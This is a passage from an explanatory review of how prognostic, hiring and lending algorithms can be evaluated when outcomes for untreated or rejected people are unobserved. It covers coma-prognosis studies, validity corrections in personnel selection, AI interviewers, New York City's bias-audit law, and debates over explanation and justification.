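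The models also ranked patients differently, so they differed in more than their overall level of optimism. For one patient, the model based on the most optimistic expert predicted a chance of over 70%, while the model that copied similar patients' outcomes predicted less than 5%. For another patient, the second model gave the higher chance.

Each method depends on an assumption that is doubtful or known to be false. Leaving out the unknown cases and giving extra weight to similar patients have the same weaknesses here as in lending. Doctors withdrew treatment from patients who seemed worse, sometimes because of information missing from the data, such as what a family told them. When the signs were very bad, they almost always withdrew it. Assuming that every withdrawal was correct defeats the purpose of a model meant to improve on doctors' decisions.

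Some of the difference between the models comes from rounding, which lowered the figures for the models that used all the experts' estimates. The researchers converted each expert's answer to the top of its range, so "more than 1% and up to 5%" became 5%. If one expert gave that answer and two saw no chance at all, the average was 1.7%, above the 1% threshold. The usual test is still inadequate, because it couldn't detect the effects of this rounding either.

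Schoeffer and colleagues suggest that developers instead predict something observable, such as how experts have judged similar patients or whether those experts tend to disagree. A doctor could treat a prediction of disagreement as a reason to get a second opinion. This would be useful, but the family would still not know how likely the patient is to recover.

### Scoring known and unknown cases separately

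*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, August 2026), a follow-up, uses two separate tests instead of one. It compares models' predictions with actual outcomes for 1,068 patients and with the experts' average estimates for 1,429 others. The estimates came from the same panel, so the study doesn't provide new evidence that the experts were right.

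The researchers trained a series of models to minimize

error on known outcomes + *λ* × average of (predicted chance − experts' average estimate)²,

where the second part covers the patients with unknown outcomes. When *λ* is zero, the experts have no influence, and raising it pulls the predictions towards their estimates. The researchers could also give more weight to patients who were known to have had poor outcomes, and did so in the second and third models below.

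Where outcomes are known, the table includes the *Brier score*, which is the average squared difference between the predicted chance of recovery and the actual outcome, scored as 1 for recovery and 0 for a poor outcome. Lower is better, and a model that gave everyone a 50% chance would score 0.25.

| Influence of the experts | AUROC, known outcomes | Brier score, known outcomes | Average gap from experts' estimates, unknown outcomes |
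|---|---|---|---|
| None (*λ* = 0) | 0.882 | 0.116 | 41 percentage points |
| Moderate (*λ* = 0.5) | 0.883 | 0.230 | 12 percentage points |
| Strong (*λ* = 4) | 0.884 | 0.407 | 5 percentage points |

The AUROC hardly changes between models, because it depends only on how each model ranks patients with known outcomes, but the other columns show large differences. The first model gave patients with unknown outcomes a much higher chance of recovery than the experts did, unsurprisingly, since 68% of the patients it was trained on had recovered. The third came close to the experts' estimates, but its predictions for patients with known outcomes were worse than giving everyone a 50% chance, because its estimates were now too low even for patients who did recover.

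The 41-point gap is a good reason to distrust the first model, because the experts had seen brain scans and EEGs, while the model had only basic facts such as age, heart rhythm and early responses to pain. But a small gap is weak evidence that a model is accurate. Most of the experts' estimates were very low, so a model could come close to them by giving nearly every patient almost no chance. Shen and colleagues found that the third model distinguished poorly between patients the experts considered hopeless and those they gave some hope.

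### Hospitals that rarely withdraw treatment

A lender can learn about the people it refuses by approving some of them at random. The equivalent here would be to continue treating patients with a poor prognosis just to learn their outcomes. Mertens and colleagues argue that this could harm the patients, because some would survive in the condition they or their families had wanted to avoid.

In some places, however, law or custom makes it rare for doctors to withdraw treatment. In *Effects of withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy on long-term neurological outcome*, Lagebrant, Lee and colleagues (2025) used data from patients in South Korea and Italy to estimate what would have happened to patients elsewhere if treatment had continued. They looked in a Korean registry and an Italian study for patients similar to 497 patients in two international trials whose doctors had withdrawn treatment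 on neurological grounds more than 72 hours after the arrest.

To find matches, the researchers calculated each patient's chance of having treatment withdrawn, based on facts such as age, how long it took to restart the heart and whether anyone saw the collapse. They paired patients with similar chances and the same number of unfavourable signs from the 2021 European guidelines, such as missing reflexes or a severely abnormal EEG. A good recovery meant being independent in basic daily activities six months later.

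| Matched patients | Pairs | Good recovery after withdrawal | Good recovery among controls | Controls who survived with severe disability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two or more signs, Korean controls | 133 | 0 | 0 | 20 (15%) |
| Two or more signs, Italian controls | 69 | 0 | 0 | 17 (25%) |
| Any number of signs, Korean controls | 298 | 1 (0.3%) | 55 (18%) | 41 (14%) |
| Any number of signs, Italian controls | 166 | 0 | 43 (26%) | 37 (22%) |

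The first two rows support the guidelines. Nobody with two or more unfavourable signs made a good recovery, even where treatment continued. The Korean and Italian data contained 413 such patients, including those who weren't matched. If the true chance of a good recovery is *p*, the chance of seeing no good recoveries in *n* patients is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 413 patients, this falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.7%, so the true rate is unlikely to be much higher than that.

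Elmer and colleagues warn, however, that doctors who don't withdraw treatment may still treat patients less intensively if they expect a poor outcome, so the prediction could be partly self-fulfilling in Korea and Italy too. Withdrawal also changed what happened to some patients with two or more signs. All of the matched patients in the trials died, while 15% to 25% of their controls survived with severe disability. The guidelines count both death and severe disability as poor outcomes, but some families would not see them as equivalent. Some of these survivors might have had a good outcome under the American study's more generous definition, which included patients who left hospital conscious but dependent on others.

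The lower two rows are more worrying. The study's abstract presents the 18% and 26% as results for patients with at most one unfavourable sign, but the detailed results show they cover all the matched patients, about half of whom had two or more. No control with two or more signs recovered well, so all the good recoveries must have been among controls with at most one. The rate of good recovery in that group was therefore about 37% in Korea (55 of 148) and 46% in Italy (43 of 94).

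Those rates probably overstate how many patients died unnecessarily. Half of the withdrawals came 143 hours or more after the arrest, and patients who had already woken by then would not have been candidates for withdrawal. The matching didn't account for whether the controls were still unconscious at the same point, so some of them may have woken earlier. The two groups also differed in ways that matching may not have corrected. For example, the trials mostly enrolled patients whose arrest had a heart-related cause, while the Korean and Italian studies included all causes.

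Withdrawal may have prevented many good recoveries, even though another comparison found similar recovery rates in the trials and the controls. When the researchers matched all eligible patients, including those whose treatment continued, 31% to 32% recovered well in both groups. They estimate that 85 to 88 of the 497 people whose treatment ended would have recovered well if it had continued. Across all 2,768 eligible trial patients, that is only about 3 percentage points, which slightly better care in the trials could have hidden.

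### A German study with no withdrawal for four weeks

*Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* (Goetze, Rémi and colleagues, 2026) reports on 101 patients at eight German hospitals who were still comatose three days after a cardiac arrest and whose doctors did not withdraw treatment in the first 28 days. A year later, 33 had recovered well, which could include needing some help, and 68 had died or had more serious disabilities.

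The researchers counted unfavourable results on four tests: eye reflexes, EEG, the brain's response to a nerve pulse, and a blood marker of nerve damage. Of the 15 patients with two or more unfavourable results in the first week, one recovered well, and that patient had no unfavourable results by the second week. When the researchers instead used the latest results from the first 14 days, none of the 16 patients with two or more unfavourable results recovered well.

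None out of 16 is weak evidence on its own, because by the same calculation as before, the true rate of good recovery could be as high as 17%. The much larger Korean and Italian groups make the result more convincing, although the German researchers didn't include brain scans and so tested only part of the guidelines. The rule also leaves most patients with an uncertain prognosis, as it identified fewer than a quarter of those who later had poor outcomes.

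The study doesn't entirely avoid the problem of withdrawal, either. The researchers left out 39 patients whose doctors withdrew treatment within 28 days. Doctors and families knew the test results, and the researchers didn't systematically record causes of death or later decisions to limit treatment. Some of the 43 deaths during the year may therefore have happened because a poor prognosis led to limits on treatment.

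Goetze and colleagues found that, on average, the 39 excluded patients didn't look like people who might have recovered. For example, the brain's response to a nerve pulse was missing in 48% of them, compared with 7% of patients who had poor outcomes under continued treatment and none of those who recovered. In a model based on the 101 patients, 27 of the 30 excluded patients with complete data had at least a 90% chance of a poor outcome.

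This makes it less likely that most of the withdrawals were mistakes, but the model's predictions could be wrong for patients who were sicker than nearly everyone in its training data. One excluded patient, aged 36, was an exception, with a predicted chance of a poor outcome of only 20%. The three patients with the lowest predicted risks had serious illnesses affecting other organs, which may have been the reason for ending treatment.

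### Testing a rule and testing a prognosis

These comparisons can test a rule, such as "patients with two or more unfavourable signs do not recover well", because a rule applies to many people and some of them continue to receive treatment. But they can't show whether the prognosis for a particular patient was right. Suppose the true rate of good recovery among patients with two or more signs is 0.7%, the upper limit from the Korean and Italian data. If a hospital withdrew treatment from 1,000 such patients, about seven who would have recovered well with continued treatment would die, and the hospital could never identify them.

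Mertens and colleagues mention examining the brain after death as a possible way to confirm a prognosis. This might help a little, since it could reveal how much damage there was, but someone would still have to judge whether a person with that damage could have recovered.

No comparable rule justifies withdrawal for patients with one unfavourable sign or none. The European guidelines recommend continuing to observe these patients and retesting them. In the German study, five of the 18 patients with one unfavourable result in the first week recovered well, and four of those five had no unfavourable results by the second week. Waiting lets doctors correct a prognosis while the patient is still alive, but it also means more time in intensive care and a greater risk of survival with severe disability.

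Developers can test prognostic software the same way they test a prognostic rule, and Mertens and colleagues recommend training and testing it on patients from places where withdrawal of life support is uncommon. A hospital that then used the software to guide withdrawals would still need new results from such places, because hardly any of its own patients would recover after a poor prognosis, even if the software had become less accurate.

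## Hiring: no outcome for the rejected and no agreed standard for the hired

Doctors who treat coma patients largely agree on what a good recovery is, even if they draw the line in different places, but employers agree much less about what makes a good employee. Like lenders, employers also never see how the people they turned away would have done. An employer can use more data to estimate how rejected applicants would have performed, but not to decide what should count as good performance.

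Both gaps are large in the records of an American Fortune 500 company that Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) studied in *Hiring as Exploration*. The company received 88,666 applications for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science, interviewed about 5% of the applicants and hired 0.6%. Even if every hire did well, the share of applicants who could have done well might be anything from 0.6% to 100%. For the nearly 49,000 applications from the first two years, the researchers had only 296 performance ratings, on a three-point scale.

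### A good hire and a good choice

Robbins argues that nobody can verify an algorithm's claim that someone is a "good candidate", because members of hiring committees reasonably disagree about what to look for. Some academics, for example, give weight to a researcher's h-index, a number based on publications and citations, while others would rather read a sample of the candidate's writing. Robbins also argues that a hired person's success in the job doesn't show that the choice was correct, because a terrible candidate may happen to do very well and the employer may have passed over a better one.

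A single hire's success is only weak evidence that the employer chose well, because someone with poor prospects may succeed thanks to an easy first project or an excellent manager. To show that nobody better had applied, the employer would need to see every rejected applicant do the same job.

Neither objection rules out checking a hiring rule's average results. Suppose a firm has 800 similar sales jobs to fill. It uses rule A for 400 of them, chosen at random, and rule B for the rest. After a year, 70% of the people hired under A have met their sales targets, compared with 60% under B. Luck affects individual results, but it mostly evens out over 400 hires. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 3 to 17 percentage points, so A is very probably the better rule for meeting sales targets. The firm can conclude this without knowing how any rejected applicant would have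 done.

The comparison doesn't show that A is the best possible rule, or that it picked the best person for any particular job. It also won't persuade a manager who thinks sales targets are the wrong measure. Robbins has a stronger argument here, which is that people disagree about the considerations behind a choice, not just its outcome. A larger sample won't help managers agree on whether someone who meets every target but drives colleagues away is a good employee.

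### Estimating a test's validity from the people hired

Personnel psychologists study average results by comparing people's scores on a hiring test with their job performance. They call the correlation between the two the test's *validity*. A validity of 0 means the scores are no guide to performance, and 1 means they predict it perfectly. If scores and performance both follow bell curves, a validity of 0.3 means the higher scorer of two random applicants would be the better worker about 60% of the time.

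An employer can calculate this correlation only for people it hired. If it hired them for their high test scores, their scores will all be fairly similar, which makes the test look less useful than it is. This is called *range restriction*, and psychologists have a standard correction for it:

estimated validity among all applicants = *r* × *u* / √(1 + *r*²(*u*² − 1)),

where *r* is the correlation among the people hired, and *u* is the spread (standard deviation) of scores among applicants divided by the spread among hires. If *r* is 0.25 and *u* is 1.5, the estimate is

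0.25 × 1.5 / √(1 + 0.0625 × 1.25) = 0.375/1.038 = 0.36.

The formula assumes that performance rises with test scores along the same straight line for rejected applicants as for hires, with the same scatter around it. If the variance of performance among hires (the square of its spread) is 1, the test accounts for *r*² of it and the scatter for the other 1 − *r*². Scores vary more among applicants, so the test's part grows to *r*²*u*² while the scatter's part stays the same. The total is then 1 + *r*²(*u*² − 1), and the validity among applicants is the square root of the test's share of that total.

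This is a form of the missing-at-random assumption, and it can fail in hiring for the same reason as in lending. An employer may hire a few low scorers because they were impressive at interview. These hires will probably do better than the other low scorers would have, so the test will look less useful than it is, and even the corrected figure will be too low.

### The dispute over the correction

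The correction is large if the employer selected people directly on the test. According to *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), hiring the top half of applicants by test score reduces the spread of scores to about 60% of the spread among all applicants. That makes *u* about 1.67, and the correction raises an observed correlation of 0.25 to 0.40.

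But in about 80% of validity studies, researchers give the test to current employees. The employer chose them by another method, such as an interview, so their scores on the new test should still vary widely. Sackett and colleagues calculated that the spread of scores usually stays at 90% or more of its original value if the old method correlates at 0.5 or less with the new test and the employer hired more than one applicant in ten. The correction would then raise 0.25 only to about 0.28.

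Researchers who combined many studies had often calculated *u* from the few that tested applicants, then applied it to all of them. Sackett and colleagues argued that this had inflated the field's best-known figures, and recommended making no correction where there is no sound basis for estimating *u*. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, compare their revised estimates with those in an influential 1998 summary by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter:

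| Selection method | Validity, 1998 | Validity, revised |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview (same planned questions for everyone) | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Work sample (doing part of the job) | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 |

Some of the changes come from newer data rather than the correction. For cognitive tests, the revision lowers the estimated chance that the higher scorer of two applicants would be the better worker from about 67% to 60%. A later analysis of 113 studies from this century put the tests' validity lower still, at 0.23.

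These figures affect who gets jobs, because the average gap between Black and white people's scores is larger on cognitive tests than on the other methods Sackett and colleagues compared. Under the old estimates, dropping the cognitive test from a set of six selection methods lowers their combined validity from 0.66 to 0.46. Under the new ones, validity falls only from 0.61 to 0.56, so an employer who drops the test to get a more diverse workforce would lose much less validity than the old estimates implied.

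In *To correct or not to correct for range restriction*, Oh, Mendoza and Le (2023) object that range restriction can exist even when there is little good information about it. They cite evidence that the spread of cognitive test scores among employees is typically between 70 and 80 percent of the spread among applicants, which could justify raising a correlation of 0.25 to as much as 0.35. When the spread among applicants is unknown, they would estimate it from applicants across the national workforce, then reduce it somewhat because people who apply for the same job tend to be more alike. They also note that large reviews found similar correlations whether researchers tested applicants or employees, which suggests that range restriction was similar too. That is only weak evidence, since applicants may also try harder or answer less honestly, which could hide a difference in range restriction.

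Sackett and colleagues accept that restriction can be severe among existing employees, for example if an employer hired fewer than one in ten applicants using a very similar test. They consider it implausible that this was typical of the studies they reviewed. Both sides accept the formula but disagree about the value of *u*, which is unknown for most of the old studies because nobody gave the test to the applicants.

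An employer can avoid this part of the dispute by testing every applicant and keeping the scores of those it rejects. It would still have to assume that the straight-line relationship between scores and job performance continues below the scores of the people it hired, unless it also hired some low scorers at random, as a few lenders have done with loans. It also cannot simply adopt the published averages, because validity varies between settings. Sackett and colleagues estimate that the validity of structured interviews averages 0.42 but ranges from 0.18 to 0.66 across the middle 80% of settings.

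### An algorithm for choosing whom to interview

Li and colleagues studied an earlier stage of hiring, when recruiters read applications and decide whom to interview. They trained two algorithms on one company's applications from 2016 and 2017, then simulated their choices among about 40,000 applications from 2018 and early 2019. One algorithm chose the applicants with the highest predicted chance of getting and accepting a job if interviewed. The other added a bonus for uncertainty, which made it more likely to choose kinds of applicants the company had rarely interviewed. Both kept learning during the simulation, but only from the results of chosen applicants whom the company had actually interviewed.

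Li and colleagues first looked only at applicants who were interviewed, since the others had no recorded result. Those with high scores from either algorithm were much more likely to be hired than those with low scores. The kinds of applicants that recruiters tended to favour were no more likely to be hired than other interviewees.

The researchers then reweighted the interviewed applicants to estimate results for everyone who applied. By this estimate, the company would have hired 32% of the people the first algorithm chose, 27% of those the second chose, and 10% of those the recruiters chose. Reweighting is easier to defend here than in lending or bail because the recruiters never met the applicants and the researchers had most of the information the recruiters saw.

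Because the company assigned applications at random, Li and colleagues could also compare strict recruiters with lenient ones, as other researchers had done with judges. The applicants strict recruiters chose did no better at interview, which suggests that recruiters were not spotting talent that the data missed. Li and colleagues also estimated hiring rates for borderline applicants, whom only a lenient recruiter would have interviewed. The rate was 8.5% for the half that the first algorithm scored higher and 5.6% for the other half. For the second algorithm, the rates were 8.5% and 6.3%. Chance could explain gaps of this size, so the main evidence for the algorithms is the reweighted comparison.

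All of this counts an applicant as a success if the company hired them. This makes sense for a company that wants to waste fewer interviews, since 90% of its interviews did not lead to a hire. But the company's own staff decide who gets an offer, so the measure reflects their prejudices. Li and colleagues cite research on elite firms where recruiters favoured applicants who shared their hobbies, such as squash. At such a firm, an algorithm that learned to pick squash players would score well on this measure even if they were no better at the work.

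The few performance records available mildly favour the algorithms. Applicants whom the recruiters would have been most likely to interview were less likely to get a top rating once hired, while the algorithms' scores had a weak positive relation to ratings or none. Selection could produce this pattern even if the recruiters had good judgement. Someone with an unimpressive application gets hired only if they do very well at interview, so the hires who looked weakest on paper may be unusually talented. A similar effect caused software trained only on patients whom doctors had tested to classify healthy heart traces as dangerous. Li and colleagues also warn that selection may have distorted these results.

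### An experiment with AI interviewers

A randomized experiment avoids most of these difficulties. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports one run with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment company hiring for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. The experiment randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters then reviewed every interview, along with the results of a language and reasoning test, and decided whether to offer the job, so the experiment tested AI only as an interviewer.

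*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of recruitment systems, reports that the company received 70,884 applications. The main comparison covers 53,660 of them, which the researchers assigned directly to a human or an AI interviewer. Recruiters made offers to 9.73% of applicants in the AI group and 8.70% in the human group, so the offer rate was 12% higher in the AI group. Applicants in the AI group were also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to stay at least a month, the two measures the company uses to judge success.

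Those last two figures count everyone who applied, so part of the rise comes from making more offers. If people offered jobs in both groups had been equally likely to start and stay, 12% more offers would have produced about 12% more people who stayed a month. Retention among applicants who accepted an offer is a better sign of quality, and those interviewed by AI were 6% more likely to be in the job after a month (p = 0.036). There is no sign here that making more offers meant accepting weaker candidates, as it often does. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* reports that about half of the company's recruiters had predicted worse retention with AI interviews.

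Robbins's argument does not rule out this kind of check on average results. The recruiters' scores are weaker evidence. Recruiters rated applicants higher after AI interviews, but they were comparing those interviews with ones they had conducted themselves. Whether someone starts work and stays depends much less on the recruiter's opinion.

A month is a short time, though, and people may stay in a job they do badly. In a revised version of the study, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) also report no decline in the productivity of the people hired. The results may not carry over to jobs where good performance is harder to define. In the AI interviews, 5% of applicants quit because they didn't want to talk to an AI, and technical faults affected another 7%. The recruitment company had no role in the analysis, but Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory position there after the study.

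AI interviews can also change who stays in the applicant pool. *Better Together* (2025) invited all 4,323 applicants for four real jobs to a 30-to-40-minute AI interview, and only 1,108 completed it. People who finish may want the job more, so an employer could get better hires even if nobody read the interviews. To separate this effect from the effect of reading the interviews, the study showed different recruiters different amounts of information about the same 1,108 people.

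### Proxies for a good employee

All studies of hiring need a recorded outcome as a stand-in for good work. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes between the target, which is what people care about, and the proxy that an algorithm learns to predict. Anyone who trains a model on manager ratings assumes some relationship between ratings and job performance, often without saying so. Testing the model on more ratings cannot test that assumption, because the data don't include job performance itself.

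Guerdan and colleagues identify five ways in which a proxy can mislead, and all of them can occur in hiring:

- **Measurement error:** a manager gives good ratings to people who are pleasant to work with.
- **Intervention effects:** the job changes the person, for example through training.
- **Selective labels:** nobody rates the applicants the employer rejected.
- **Selection bias:** past recruiters favoured certain groups, so the data contain few people from others.
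- **Confounding:** recruiters noticed something, such as enthusiasm, that affected both their decision and the person's later work but is missing from the data.

Common proxies have different weaknesses:

| Proxy | Why it may differ from good work |
|---|---|
| Manager's rating | Managers have favourites and different standards, and may know the person's test score |
| Staying in the job | Good workers leave for better offers, and others stay because they have none |
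| Promotion | It depends on vacancies and often on the same manager's opinion |
| Past hiring decisions | They record what recruiters liked, not how anyone worked |

Past hiring decisions have a particularly bad reputation. Li and colleagues mention an Amazon system that penalized applications containing the word "women's", and a résumé screener that treated the name Jared and having played lacrosse at school as the two strongest signs of a good applicant. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) uses past decisions more carefully. Like the proposal for filling in the outcomes of jailed defendants, its method relies on experts only where they consistently agree. In a test on calls to a child abuse hotline, the method helped to identify children whom the workers considered at risk but whom the recorded outcome missed.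 However, experts can also agree because they share mistaken beliefs, which would be a serious concern with recruiters who all prefer the same universities.

Manager ratings are also noisy. Psychologists allow for this by dividing a test's validity by the square root of the ratings' *reliability*, roughly the correlation expected between two separate ratings of the same people. Sackett and colleagues first assumed a rating reliability of 0.60 when estimating the validity of assessment centres, where candidates carry out simulated work tasks. Employers mostly use these centres to choose managers, and new research put the reliability of ratings of managers at 0.46, so Sackett and colleagues raised their validity estimate from 0.29 to 0.33. The increase came from the lower reliability of the ratings, not from better evidence about assessment centres.

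This correction adjusts for random error but not for shared bias. If managers all overrate confident people, their ratings will agree closely and look reliable. It's also often unclear what the ratings measure. Sackett and colleagues complain that studies may describe performance only as a combination of eight items, without saying whether those include helping colleagues or breaking rules.

One way to test a proxy is to see whether a model trained on it also predicts other plausible measures of success. Li and colleagues' results were mixed. A version of their first algorithm trained to predict job offers was significantly related to top performance ratings but not to promotions. The second algorithm, when trained to predict who was hired, was related to promotions but not to ratings. An employer's choice between the two could therefore depend on which measure it preferred. However, the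 data included ratings for only 180 people and promotion records for only 233, so chance may explain the difference.

Guerdan and colleagues also recommend the "Oracle Test", a thought experiment in which people imagine a model that predicts the proxy perfectly and consider what would still worry them. Even a model that predicted exactly who would stay for a month might favour people who had no other job offers.

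### What New York City's audits measure

Official audits of hiring software may involve no judgment of who is a good worker. Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has barred employers from using an automated hiring tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year, according to Mayuga (2025), head of the city agency that enforces the law. Employers must also publish information about the audit.

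The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. If the tool selects 200 of 1,000 men and 150 of 1,000 women, the selection rates are 20% and 15%, and the women's *impact ratio* is 15/20, or 0.75. For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The law sets no minimum ratio.

No outcomes are missing from this calculation, because it needs only each applicant's group and the tool's decision. For the same reason, it contains no information about whether the tool picks good workers. A lottery would produce impact ratios close to 1 if enough people applied. Li and colleagues' results show how much the two questions can differ:

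| Who chose the interviewees | Selection rate of Black and Hispanic applicants, divided by that of everyone else | Estimated share the company would hire |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 0.69 | 10% |
| Algorithm using the highest predictions | 0.29 | 32% |
| Algorithm with a bonus for uncertainty | 2.15 | 27% |

The middle column comes from the published shares of applicants and interviewees. An audit under the New York law would use narrower groups and compare each with the group selected most often. It would still show the same large differences, but it would not show anything in the last column.

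Selection rates that are equal overall can also hide unequal treatment. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* describes an audit of a public employment system with about 497,000 records matching candidates to vacancies. Selection looked equal between groups overall, but the auditor found disparities linked to salary, age and combinations of characteristics. Local Law 144 requires auditors to examine combinations of sex and race or ethnicity, but not age.

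In a December 2025 audit, New York State's Comptroller called New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144, its AI hiring law, "ineffective" (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). State auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations where the city agency had found one (RiskTemplate, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained*, 2026). The agency has promised to adopt most of the auditors' recommendations (Timko and Schmidt, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*).

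Other places are adding their own rules. Under changes to Illinois law that took effect on January 1, 2026, employers must tell people when they use AI in employment decisions and may not use it in a discriminatory way (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). An employer could meet both requirements with software that is no better than chance at finding good workers.

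## What can be relied on when a decision cannot be checked

An employer can pass New York City's audit without showing that its software picks good workers. If nobody can check directly whether it does, the employer needs another reason to rely on the software, as does a bank or court in the same position. Researchers have proposed five main responses: keeping such decisions away from machines, requiring explanations, requiring good reasons or a good record, letting people test the system that judged them, and running trials of the whole policy.

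### Keeping the decision away from machines

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, argues that some decisions, such as refusing a loan, need an explanation whoever makes them, because of the harm they can do. Since machine learning gives no adequate reasons for its outputs, he would not let it make these decisions, though he would accept software that follows rules people have written. He does not object to machine learning that flags a suspicious card payment, because the cardholder can say whether the payment was genuine.

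It can be hard to tell which uses are harmless. Another of Robbins's low-risk examples is software that monitors emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It was 93% accurate, compared with 73% for human operators, and on average 30 seconds faster. Robbins argues that it cannot cause harm, because if it misses a cardiac arrest, the patient is no worse off than without it. But he acknowledges in a footnote that operators may come to assume that all is well when the software gives no warning.

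In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) object to decisions in which machine learning predicts something about a person's future and someone acts on the prediction. This covers much of the software used in bail, lending and hiring, but not a program that classifies moles, since a mole is already cancerous or harmless when the program examines it. They consider any such predictive system "illegitimate by default" unless its developer can show how it avoids seven common flaws.

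| Flaw | Example |
|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | A student likely to drop out because of a move to another city gains little from extra help |
| The software predicts a proxy | A health programme predicted patients' costs in place of their needs |
| The training data come from different people or places | In some areas that use the PSA bail score, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in its training data |
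| Some futures are hard to predict | A model with two facts about each defendant nearly matched COMPAS, an American risk score with access to 137 |
| Errors fall unequally on different groups | If two groups have different rearrest rates, a well-calibrated score will usually produce different false-alarm rates |
| People cannot contest the result | A Dutch system wrongly accused 30,000 parents of welfare fraud |
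| People adapt to the test | COMPAS asks defendants about their attitudes, and they can guess which answers look best |

Wang and colleagues reviewed 387 articles, reports and web pages, found 47 possible examples of such systems, and examined eight closely. They found concrete evidence for 22 of the 56 combinations of system and flaw. For the other 34, they relied on research into similar systems or on their own analysis. They attribute the lack of concrete evidence partly to developers' secrecy. Secrecy is a good reason to demand more information, but it does not show that a flaw is present.

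In 2017, the health software company Epic released a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and claimed an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. A 2021 study measured 0.63. Outsiders could check the claim because hospitals find out which patients develop sepsis. A bank could not detect a similar shortfall among people it refused loans, because it does not learn whether they would have repaid. Critics often cannot obtain the outcomes they would need to test a system, which supports putting the burden of proof on developers.

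The main objection is that people also make predictions, and theirs are often worse. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* describes a long-standing finding that statistical models usually match or outperform human experts in direct comparisons. A loan officer without software also relies on proxies and never learns whether refused applicants would have repaid.

Wang and colleagues reply that institutions have alternatives to human intuition. They could use a simple formula that staff can work out by hand, fixed categories such as age, or a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard. A simple formula may still be a prediction, with many of the same flaws. The lottery is more promising because it also produces useful data, as random acceptance does in lending. It would suit research grants better than bail, where equal treatment matters more. Wang and colleagues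 also accept that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative, including having no system, would leave the flaws in place or cause other serious harm.

### Explaining the output

Programs such as SHAP estimate how much each piece of information contributed to another program's output. For a refused loan, SHAP might point to the applicant's debts and short credit history.

In his 2019 paper, Robbins argued that requiring such explanations leads to a dilemma, because someone at the bank has to judge whether the considerations in the explanation are acceptable. If the bank already knows which ones are, it can write them into ordinary rules and doesn't need machine learning. If it doesn't know, it cannot tell from the explanation whether to accept the decision.

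This overlooks a middle case, in which a bank knows that it may consider debts but not race, but doesn't know how much weight to give debts. The bank could use machine learning to find the weights and explanations to look for forbidden considerations. Robbins's 2025 paper contains a partial answer, which is that software can find substitutes for race, such as combinations of names and addresses, that nobody would recognize in an explanation.

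In that paper, Robbins also argues that explanations have no ethical value where a check exists. A biopsy, for example, already gives the doctor the control over a diagnosis that an explanation is meant to provide. Without a check, he argues, nobody can tell whether an explanation is accurate, because it translates patterns that people cannot put into words. He compares producing such an explanation to asking an outside committee to guess why a hiring committee chose someone, without speaking to anyone on the hiring committee.

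But doctors usually don't biopsy a mole that the software clears, and an accurate explanation could help them decide when to do so.

*Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) argues that accurate systems still need explanation, because people usually make the final decision and can decide badly even with accurate software. In one experiment it cites, people judging whether hotel reviews were deceptive were right 55.5% of the time on their own and 53.9% of the time with advice from software that was 86% accurate. When they disagreed with the software, they kept their own answer 72% of the time. In another study, of 181 recruiters, those with 85% accurate software did worse than those with 75% accurate software, apparently because they put in less effort.

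Explanations would improve decisions if they helped people recognize when the software was wrong, but the evidence that they do is limited so far. Buijsman acknowledges that common methods, such as listing the most important inputs, have brought little or no improvement, although explanations designed for a specific task reduced overreliance in a few studies. Researchers could measure these effects only because they knew the right answers. In hiring or lending, an explanation might make a manager more confident without anyone being able to tell whether the decisions had improved.

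Buijsman proposes giving software a role that lets people explain the final decision without referring to the software. For example, a hospital program can suggest which tests to run for possible sepsis, leaving doctors to make the diagnosis from the results. At one health insurer, software approves straightforward claims and passes the rest to employees, who decide without its help. Anyone whose claim is refused can ask a person for the reasons. The arrangement is sensible, but the employee knows that the software did not approve the claim, so the employee's judgement is not fully independent of the software's.

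### Good reasons or a good record

Another proposal is to ask for a justification instead of an explanation. An explanation describes how the software reached its output, while a justification gives reasons why the output is right. Suppose a bank's software refuses a loan because of the applicant's postcode and type of phone, which happen to be related to debt. A second program then calculates that the repayments would take 60% of the applicant's income. That is a good reason to refuse, even though the first program did not use it. It is also more useful than the postcode, because the loan officer can check the figure and the applicant can dispute it or ask for a smaller loan.

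The second program could find a respectable reason for a decision with a bad cause. Suppose the software refuses loans to women when repayments would exceed 30% of their income, but refuses men only above 40%. Either limit might be reasonable, so each refusal letter looks fair on its own. Supporters of justification reply that auditors should compare the reasons given across many decisions. That would expose a double standard this simple, but one would be harder to detect if every letter cited a different mix of reasons. Even consistent reasons could be poor predictors of repayment.

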